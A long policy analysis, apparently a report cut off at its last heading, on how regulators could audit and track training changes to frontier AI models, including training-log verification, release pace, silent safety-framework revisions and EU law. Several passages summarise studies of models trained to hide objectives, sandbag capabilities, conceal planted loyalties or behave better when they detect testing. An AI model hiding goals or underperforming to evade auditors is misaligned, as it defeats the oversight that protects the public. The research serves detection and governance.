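Black-box testing can miss a lot because nobody can try every possible question, yet it is the kind of testing a regulator is most likely to be able to do. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, though a few embedded evaluators now see more.

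In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model with one objective. It also did not measure how often the teams would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

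False alarms matter a lot to a regulator because most changes are probably harmless. Suppose an agency examines 100 changes, five of them harmful, and its method wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. The agency would have 19 false alarms to investigate and at most five real problems.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, some that concealed their abilities during tests and some that did not. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify those concealing abilities, then a further 80 in which it could also train the models. It misjudged most of the models in both rounds, although it did slightly better in the second. Further training on the test tasks reliably brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had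 concealed nothing, so it worked better as a remedy than as a means of detection. The exercise involved only one auditing team and five models, so it cannot give a general success rate.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared kinds of access on a larger scale. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of flattery, and trained it not to confess. They produced 56 models by varying the training methods. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

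| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool had supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus answers produced while pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

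The best tools were black-box, though they required more freedom than an ordinary chat window gives. Tools that examine a model's internals helped in some cases. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight when it also had a tool that picks out concepts in the model's activations. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then trained not to confess it, by the more effective of two methods. On these models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Pushing models towards honesty made the results worse, because they often confessed to faults they did not have.

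Regulators may still need access to a model's internals despite these results. The agent ran on a small model, often used its tools badly, and had neither the training data nor a copy of the model from before the change. A reviewer of development changes could ask for that earlier copy. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than by asking questions.

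Comparing two versions of a model could also give a regulator early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activations linked to toxic characters in fiction and other texts. The pattern grew noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, although their behavioural test still found no misalignment. They caution that this was a fairly easy audit, because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and the training had been brief. The method also needs the earlier checkpoint, which the developer may have deleted.

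The model's reasoning can be just as revealing. For *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in medical models and set an AI agent to find them. When the agent used black-box tools, its success correlated strongly with how often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This makes the accidents that exposed models' reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI more serious for regulators, because such accidents could deprive outside auditors of one of their best sources of evidence. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) also notes that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual.

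### Proving what training took place

Knowing exactly what went into a model makes an auditor's job much easier, but the developer could lie about it. Researchers have worked on three ways to prove a claim such as that a company left biological sequence data out of a training run: repeating some of the training to check a log, producing a mathematical proof, and using hardware to certify the computation.

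To create a training log, the developer saves checkpoints and records the data and settings used between them. An inspector picks a stretch of training, repeats it from its first checkpoint with the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer used different data, the weights should not match. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that forged logs have passed the original version of this check and took less computation to produce than honest training.

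Two proposals from 2023 built on the idea. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that each snapshot matched a training run the company had declared. The design had several unsolved problems, and it did not cover small training runs or the hundreds of thousands of chips that companies had already bought. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test that needs little computing power and relies on a model's brief memorization of the data it has just seen. Their checks could use as little as 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training. The researchers could not prove that the checks were secure, and they expected the checks to miss changes to just a few pieces of data.

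The methods have since improved. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system in which software makes a signed log entry at every training step. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the step. It also depends on the entry before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. The software also repeats a random 1% of the steps while training continues. If a developer faked 100 steps, these repeats alone would miss all of them 37% of the time (0.99^100). For 460 faked steps, the chance falls to about 1%. The fingerprints of the weights make it harder to change the weights between two entries without detection. A secret extra stage at the end would also fail the check, because the final weights would not match the log.

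Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. It detected added, removed and swapped data almost every time when the amount was enough to poison a model, whereas the 2023 memory test could not reliably detect additions. In their main tests, which split training across two processors, training took at most 19% longer than usual. The system depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the program that signs the log, even though that program runs on the developer's own computers. Exact repetition is also difficult in training systems optimised for speed, according to *OVIG* (2026).

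A mathematical proof would require less trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof can cover every training step or only a narrower claim, such as that a checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chose. The computation needed to prove such a score does not depend on how long the training lasted, but proving every step still takes a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computing resources needed for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but the researchers calculated these figures from measurements of separate operations on artificial data and did not prove a full training run.

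Hardware can also help, because some chips can run programs in a protected area and sign a statement about which program ran, a process known as attestation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that work on this technology still focuses more on using finished models than on training. In the method described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the developer fine-tunes the model on ordinary machines and a protected processor later recomputes parts of the work, so the whole training system doesn't need protection. According to NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin Platform* page, protection on newer equipment now extends across a full rack of 72 AI processors. The page also mentions a planned site with 27,500 of these processors, or about 380 racks, so a run that filled the site would need protection across all those racks.

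None of this is part of ordinary regulation yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. Ansari also found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of checking the computing power that companies report. The review dates from April, five months before *Training Witnesses*, but the system in that paper, tested on 2 billion parameters, has not yet changed either finding.

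A perfect log would keep developers from hiding changes to training, but a regulator could still miss the effects of those changes. A regulator could read the whole log of Betley's experiment and confirm that the model was trained on 6,000 programming examples without learning that it had turned malicious. A log may also have gaps. For example, a record of every update to the weights might not show that a grader had read the model's reasoning before assigning the reward.

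### Repeated runs of one recipe

Chance also affects the result of training. The order of the data and the starting values of any new weights are usually random, so a developer can follow the same recipe twice and get two different models. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) measured this effect in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*. They wrote 36 recipes for training models to detect false answers and ran each one 59 times, 2,124 runs in total. A run failed if its model scored below 0.70; guessing would score 0.50.

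Most runs of one recipe scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed, and several of these did little better than guessing. The average was 0.884, but almost no run scored near that. A reviewer judging by the average would have approved 27 of the 36 recipes, but 15 of those 27 failed in more than one run in ten. The researchers also surveyed 300 published model cards, the documents that describe a model and its training, and found none that gave a failure rate.

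A regulator who tests one checkpoint therefore learns about that checkpoint but very little about the training recipe. This would matter if an agency approved a recipe in advance and let the company reuse it, because the same recipe can fail on new data. One small model's recipe failed in none of 59 runs on the original task but in 20 of 29 runs on data from conversations.

Chance also makes it harder to tell what a change did. If a company retrains a model without a suspect reward signal and the flattery disappears, the signal may have caused it, or the second run may just have turned out differently. More runs would help. To be 90% confident that a recipe fails no more than one time in ten, a developer needs 22 runs with no failures, because a recipe that fails one time in ten would pass 22 times in a row less than 10% of the time (0.9^22). The K2 Team's post-training took 13.3 days, so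 22 runs in succession would take about 293 days.

An auditor could check a developer's stated failure rate with fewer runs, since a few repeats that fail far more often than stated would be strong evidence against it. The auditor would need the recipe and the training data. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether frontier models vary more or less from run to run.

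### Larger models and unwilling developers

The largest K2 model has more than five times as many parameters as the models in *AuditBench*, and about 190 times as many as the largest one in *Training Witnesses*. A real update may also combine many adjustments over weeks of training, while most of the experiments involved one planted behaviour and a short run. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training. But Taylor and colleagues point out that models deliberately trained to deceive an auditor may be harder to catch than models that went wrong by accident. The success rates could therefore be too high or too low for real cases.

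Most of the experiments also assume that the developer cooperates. In every audit, the organisers gave the auditors the right model. A dishonest company could hand over a different checkpoint, or do some of its training on computers that the regulator does not know about. Monitoring hardware would catch a large secret run more easily than a small one. Betley's experiment needed only 6,000 examples, and power use and satellite pictures would not reveal a job of that size. According to Ansari, software that recognises AI training in a data centre has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

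Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and consider the top two technically and organisationally out of reach for now. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. A regulator who suspects a company of lying would still depend heavily on documents, interviews with staff and penalties for false statements.

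## Measurements of pace and disclosure

A regulator who relies on documents and interviews has to find out that a company has changed something, then keep up with later changes. Release dates give a rough idea of the pace of change. Researchers studying disclosure have mostly measured what companies publish about their safety frameworks, because anyone can compare two versions of a public text.

### Twelve months of releases

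The table counts the days between December 2025 and November 2026 on which each company released at least one new general-purpose text model. It leaves out specialised models (such as those for images, voice or biology), Google's downloadable Gemma models, OpenAI's quick-answer "Instant" models, and Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use. It includes GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI built for coding, because it had the highest general capability score of any model when it came out. A model that first appeared as a preview is counted on the date of the preview.

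Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, OpenAI's *Changelog* and Google's updates page for developers. OpenAI's dates before July come from the research group Epoch AI. The November launch dates come from two sites that track software versions, Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* and endoflife.date.

| Company | First and last release counted | Release days | Average interval | Median interval | Shortest and longest |
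|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February) to Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 12 | 25 days | 21 days | 6 and 58 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 (11 December) to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) | 11 | 34 days | 27.5 days | 7 and 77 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash (17 December) to Gemini 4 Argon (13 October) | 8 | 43 days | 41 days | 12 and 77 days |

Together that makes 31 release days in 341 days, or one every 11 days. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship releases by seven companies and found that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. This is one blogger's count, and people could disagree about which models are flagships, but a different list would be unlikely to reverse such a large fall.

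Release intervals are a poor measure of how long a model takes to build. GPT-6.1 Sol came out seven days after GPT-6 Sol, less time than the K2 Team needed for post-training alone, so OpenAI was almost certainly working on both versions at once. Comparing successive models in one product line is more useful. Anthropic released new versions of Claude Opus at intervals of 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. Google released its main Flash models at intervals of 153, 63, 23 and 20 days.

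A new version number can also mean a large change or a small one. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, and the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises 1.6 points in 42 days, the time between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Epoch AI scores the two models at 155.9 (90% range 154.1 to 157.7) and 157.7 (155.6 to 159.8), so the ranges overlap. An agency could not use a score like this to decide which release to examine more closely, because the usual difference between consecutive versions is about as small as the uncertainty in the measurement.

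Companies also change models without giving them a new version number. OpenAI offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever version ChatGPT is using. OpenAI changed the model behind that name on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, and its changelog entries for those days do not describe the changes. Google sometimes keeps an old name working after it withdraws the model. Since 8 October, when Gemini 3.7 Flash was 56 days old, Google has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

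### Testing time and AI-written code

None of the companies' lists shows how long a model was tested before release. The intervals between releases don't show this either, because a company can test one model while it sells another. Faults found soon after a launch provide some indirect evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. It advised customers who used images to rerun their own tests. In June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

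Faults got past the tests in these cases, but that does not show the tests were too short. More time does not help if a company tests for the wrong things, as the GPT-4o update showed. A regulator could still ask for the start and end dates of each major test and the checkpoint tested. The company already has this information, which would show whether testing time is shrinking as releases speed up.

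Figures for the share of code written by AI would also help, since AI-written code adds to the number of changes that people must follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He does not put a number on AI's share of the work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists a company's progress in automating its own research among the facts that disclosure rules mostly do not cover. Companies publish such facts voluntarily and to a limited extent, or not at all.

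A small rise in AI's share of a company's code can mean a large rise in the total amount of code. Suppose the company's engineers write as much code as before and AI writes the rest. If AI's share is 80%, the company produces five times as much code as before, and at 90% it produces ten times as much (1 ÷ 0.1). The increase is smaller if the engineers write less than they used to, and a long piece of code may contain only one change that matters. But all the code has to be approved, so at a share of 90%, the people who approve changes would have up to ten times as much to read, unless they leave some of the reading to another model.

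### How many reviews would be open at once

The following example is illustrative. Five developers each release a model every 42 days, and an agency spends 30 days reviewing each one. On average, the number of reviews open at once equals the number that arrive per day multiplied by the days each one takes:

(5 ÷ 42) × 30 ≈ 3.6

A small office could handle that. Now suppose that each developer logs ten training changes a week, and the agency gives each of those a 30-day review instead:

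(5 × 10 ÷ 7) × 30 ≈ 214

If every review occupied two people full time, the agency would need about seven reviewers in the first case and nearly 430 in the second. The formula also assumes that the agency finishes reviews as fast as they arrive. If it could finish only five a week, it would fall behind by 45 a week and have a backlog of 2,340 after a year.

Even for releases, averages understate how many reviews could be open at once. The dates in the table give an average of about 2.7 open reviews for the three companies, but seven of the 31 release days fell in September 2026. If a 30-day review had begun on the day of each release, all seven would have been open on 29 September. Some reviews would also have been out of date before they ended. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a review of the older model would have ended ten days after its successor came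 out. A waiting period before release, which some proposals include, would avoid that problem but could lengthen each review and so raise the number open at once.

Suspending access to one model doesn't necessarily slow the release of others. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. It launched Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, while both were still unavailable.

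An agency therefore cannot give every training change a full review and needs a way to choose which ones to review. In the example, there are 60 training changes for every release. If the agency could run five 30-day reviews at a time, it could start about 61 a year, a little over 2% of the 2,600 changes. Reviewing a random sample would find common faults but would usually miss a single bad dataset.

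A quick look at every change is more practical. If an official spent half a day on each change, about 3.6 changes would be under examination at any time, the same as for full reviews of every release. The official could then pass a few on for longer study, choosing them by kind because the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The kinds to pass on would be new reward code, data that enters near the end of training, text written by an older model with the same base, and anything that gives agents access to their own monitors. This would work only if developers described their changes honestly and the official could recognise an important change from a short description.

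Brundage and colleagues propose dividing audit work by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture in depth, review major changes when they occur, and leave fast-changing behaviour to automated monitoring. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would therefore state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when any of them stopped being true. With release intervals of 25 to 43 days, a regulator would need a similar rule to avoid vouching for models that people no longer use.

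### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

The best measurement of disclosure is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which covers changes to documents. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and each developer's own account of what it had changed. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, where a commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly. Zhu classed a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequence, who was responsible for it, or what the company would disclose.

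Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the twelve pairs had such an account, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told the reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the commitment or the general type of commitment that had changed | 134 | 34% |
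| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Under the strict standard, which requires disclosure of both the change and its direction, 64% of the changes were silent. Under the lenient standard, which counts only the last row as silent, 30% were. These rates exclude the other four pairs, which contained another 88 material changes. Those pairs belong to xAI, which published no account.

Some of the unannounced changes were important. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version drops the 2x figure and refers only to "historical rates", though the announcement said that DeepMind had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside research and government access. The next version left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and its twelve-item list of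 changes omitted this.

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. In the eight pairs with an account, 70% of weakenings were silent by the strict standard, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight. Zhu does not claim that companies hid the weakenings on purpose. The people who write the announcements may be more eager to describe what they have added.

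A long explanation did not help readers much. The share of material changes that were silent fell more clearly with the number of separate items a company listed, although eight pairs are too few to be sure. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes, 86% of which were silent, while OpenAI listed twelve items for 42 material changes, 57% of which were silent. The surest way to disclose changes is a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its framework, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to version 3.0. That revision made 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent by the strict standard. One of them removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

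The exact rates are uncertain. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49%. No other person independently checked Zhu's coding. Claude models did much of the checking, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% on the same items. It is unclear whether 64% is unusually high, because nobody has measured safety standards in other regulated industries in the same way.

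Calling these changes "silent" is slightly misleading, since the companies published the new texts and anyone could have compared them with the old ones. A computer can mark the differences in seconds, though a person still has to decide which ones matter. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Changes are harder to follow when the label stays the same. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework file with a different text but kept the web address or the version label, and two of those edits were material. A reader who checked only the version number would miss a difference that comparison with a saved copy would reveal.

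Companies in California and signatories of the EU's code of practice now have legal duties when they revise their frameworks. Silent changes made up 60% of all changes in the three pairs completed before California's law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight pairs are too few to judge the law, but they show no improvement so far.

### Transparency scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from omitting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

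Several of the weakest points are directly relevant to regulator review. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. For major decisions such as pausing development, many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and leave it unclear who has the final say. An inspector might therefore be unable to show that a company had broken its framework.

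The scores measure whether a commitment is written down, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. They also go out of date quickly. Zhu points out that a score for an old version of a framework measures a promise the company no longer makes. At least six of the twelve companies have revised their frameworks since the start of 2026, and Anthropic replaced its top-scoring text within about two months.

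The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader and scores developers on the information they disclose about their models, including how they build them. Its successive editions show transparency improving at first and then declining, according to Zhu. The index measures whether a company discloses a type of information, but not whether it reports changes to that information. A developer could earn a point for describing its training data at launch and then change the mix for the next version without disclosing it.

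### Update opacity

Disclosure can also fail when the information is public. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines what happens to people who use an AI system that keeps changing. Update opacity occurs when an expert user cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. For example, a doctor may have learned over months when to double-check a diagnostic system. After an update, the system may be more accurate overall, but the doctor's sense of when to double-check it may be wrong.

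A user may lack usable information about a change for any of three reasons. The information may not exist, because nobody recorded the change or kept a copy of the old version. It may exist but be out of reach, for example in a technical file that a doctor has no time to open in an emergency. Or it may be too technical or too vague to use. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote that an update to GPT-5.2 Instant improves "response style and quality", which is easy to read but would not help anyone explain why an answer changed.

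A small case from the same month shows the effect without any change to a model's weights. On 10 January OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time at two settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. By mistake it also reduced the time for the "Extended" setting, which people choose for more careful work. It restored that setting 25 days later, on 4 February. In the meantime, customers might have had worse answers under the same model name and setting label, with no good way to tell why.

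Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for telling users about updates. The developer would track several qualities of the system over time and tell each group of users when a change was large enough to affect how that group should rely on it. Changes far too small to need a new legal assessment could still cross such a threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that if users were told about every update, they would soon be unable to pick out the ones that matter, and if they were told about none, they would be relying on a system that no longer behaves as they expect. Stopping all updates, they argue, would let the system fall behind a changing world.

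This is sensible for users, but a regulator would have to be careful with it. A threshold works only for qualities that someone measures, so the GPT-4o update would not have crossed one for flattery, which no one was measuring. Like a user, an inspector who has spent months getting to know one version may misjudge the next. With 50 change notices a week from five developers, an agency could be as overloaded as the doctor.

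### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by asking a model the same questions at regular intervals and comparing the answers. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar approach, automated monitoring of models' behaviour. Large changes are easy to catch this way, but small ones take many more queries to detect because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

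Suppose 50% of a model's answers agree with a certain false statement, and after an unannounced change 60% do. A tester needs about 390 answers from before the change and 390 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If agreement rises only to 51%, the tester needs roughly 39,000 answers from before and 39,000 from after. A tester who tracks 100 such questions at the same 5% risk should expect about five false alarms in every round if the company has changed nothing.

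Two features used to make it easier for outside testers to detect changes in a model. When the temperature, a setting for how random the answers are, is zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so even one different answer may indicate a change. Log probabilities, the token probabilities that come with grey-box access, let testers see a small shift without collecting thousands of answers. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra supports neither custom temperatures nor log probabilities. In July Google deprecated the temperature setting and two related ones, which means developers are advised to stop using them. These changes make outside monitoring harder. A regulator could ask companies to keep the features available to approved testers.

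Even a clear result doesn't identify the cause, since changes other than retraining can also alter a model's answers. A monitor of this kind would probably have caught GPT-4o's flattery if someone had thought to ask the right questions. It would also have had a fair chance of detecting the lowered "Extended" setting, since worse answers to hard questions are easy to score. But OpenAI's customers would have learned only that something was different, and they would still have had to ask the company what had changed.

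### Changes that leave no public trace

Release dates, framework scores and outside monitoring all depend on public information, so they can miss what happens during development. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so it would not appear in a table of release dates, and outside testers had no access to it. The error that exposed models' reasoning to Anthropic's reward code did not change any framework, so framework scores would not reflect it. Customers used the affected models for months but had no version trained without the error for comparison.

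Companies used to publish more about training. Fist and colleagues recall that in 2020 OpenAI described the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail. A reader could have compared that description with the next model's and listed the differences. Companies publish no such description for most current frontier models, so nobody outside can calculate a silent revision rate for training. For the same reason, the figure of ten training changes a week in the workload example is an assumption, and it could be far too low, particularly if AI now writes much of the code.

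A regulator with access to a company's records could directly measure what share of material changes the company discloses. Software companies normally keep every past version of their code, so an inspector could draw 100 changes at random from a model's reward code and data settings, decide which were material, and check how many appeared in the system card or in the company's notices to the agency. The inspector would need the old versions as well as the company's account of them. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, for example, has what Zhu calls an itemised changelog covering four versions, but readers cannot check it because the company has withdrawn the first three texts.

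## What the laws in force require when a model changes

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to changes in frontier models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require audits from 2028, and China requires developers to keep their filings up to date. None of these laws requires a developer to get consent before changing a model during training. They rely mainly on notice and disclosure, though the EU also has a power to review. The duties often depend on words such as "material" and "substantial", which developers largely interpret for themselves.

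### When the EU's rules begin to apply

The AI Act's strictest duties for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly what other laws call frontier models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the European Commission can change by delegated act. The Commission explains how it interprets the law in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), but these are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

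The Commission considers that a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. If a company did what the K2 Team did, its new data mix, mid-training and merging of specialists would all be stages of one model's life, but the small experiments before the large run would not. A developer that adds a training stage therefore doesn't have to register a new model, but its duty to assess and reduce the risks continues without a break.

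Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies set aside computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. The notice must give that estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company calculated it. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. The notice does not have to describe the data, so a company that added biological sequences to a planned run could send the same notice it would have sent without them.

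A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting, because the computing power used for later fine-tuning and for most privately generated synthetic data adds to the total. The computing power used to train a separate reward model does not count. A company could therefore replace the reward model that scores its chatbot's answers, greatly changing the chatbot's behaviour, and only the chatbot's subsequent training would add to the total.

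### Model reports under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out the duties in detail. The Code is voluntary, but companies can show that they comply with the Act by following it. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way and can expect more questions, including about how it has modified its models.

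Signatories test their models throughout development at "trigger points" that they choose themselves, such as a training stage or an amount of computing power. Before release, they carry out a full risk assessment and write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the training method and data, how the model differs from the company's earlier ones, and how the company uses the model to build or test others. It also outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. This outline only has to be "high-level", but it is the closest these laws come to requiring advance notice of development changes.

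A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". One example in the Code is a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, new tools or more computing power for producing answers. If the developer makes such a change deliberately and plans to release it, the developer must complete a new full assessment and update the report before the release. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report.

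The AI Office doesn't have to approve the result. The company gives the Office access to an updated report within five business days of signing it off, or up to 15 if the company is acting in good faith and sends a shorter interim report at once. Customers may therefore be using the changed model before any official has read the full report.

Companies also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if nothing relevant has changed, or if they will release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that releases a more capable model every few weeks could use the second exception repeatedly, although each new model needs its own report.

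The Code has separate rules for changes to the safety framework. Signatories must send the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why they revised it. An itemised changelog would make it easier to spot undisclosed edits like those Zhu found, but only for readers who can see it. The Code requires a public summary of the framework only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

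### The test for "similarly safe" models

Signatories can skip some of this work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model released before the Code came out in July 2025, or one that has completed the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

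The new model then has to meet three conditions, which the developer checks separately for each kind of risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm. The model's scores on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference between the models, for example in design, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially worse.

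If a model passes for every risk, the developer doesn't have to provide a six-monthly update or a public summary of its report. For any risk on which the model passes, the developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release.

The test is sensible for a model that is plainly weaker than its predecessor, but harder to apply to small improvements. Each version could be similar to the one before it while the tenth is much more capable than the first, and the Code does not expressly require a comparison with the oldest version. Epoch AI's general capability scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 overlapped, so a developer could honestly find no clear difference between two consecutive models. Quick capability benchmarks may also miss a change in behaviour such as emergent misalignment. The third condition covers changes in behaviour only if the developer knows about them.

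### Modifying another company's model

When a different company modifies the model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it looks for a modification that used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most companies that fine-tune a model below that level take on none of a provider's duties. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose own changes are part of the model's lifecycle, however small.

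The Commission chose a proportion because the same fine-tuning takes more computing power on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers object that they have seen fine-tuning quickly and materially change a model's capabilities with far less computing power. The experiments on emergent misalignment support their objection. Under the Code, the original developer's safeguards should withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, so that developer still bears some of the responsibility.

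If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original computing power, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This fallback rule has an odd effect. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a modifier who knows that figure can use up to 10^26 before becoming a provider, while one who doesn't can use only a thirtieth as much.

### The separate rule for high-risk systems

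The AI Act also regulates high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A system is the finished product, and a frontier model may be one of its parts. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an AI agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, often with two different providers.

The term "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) is part of these rules for systems. It means a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the legal requirements), and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. For example, if a recruitment company started using its applicant-ranking software to decide whom to dismiss, the software's purpose would change even if its weights stayed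 the same. The model rules cover a new training stage for the underlying model, but that training could also affect whether the recruitment software still complies.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Enforcement since August 2026

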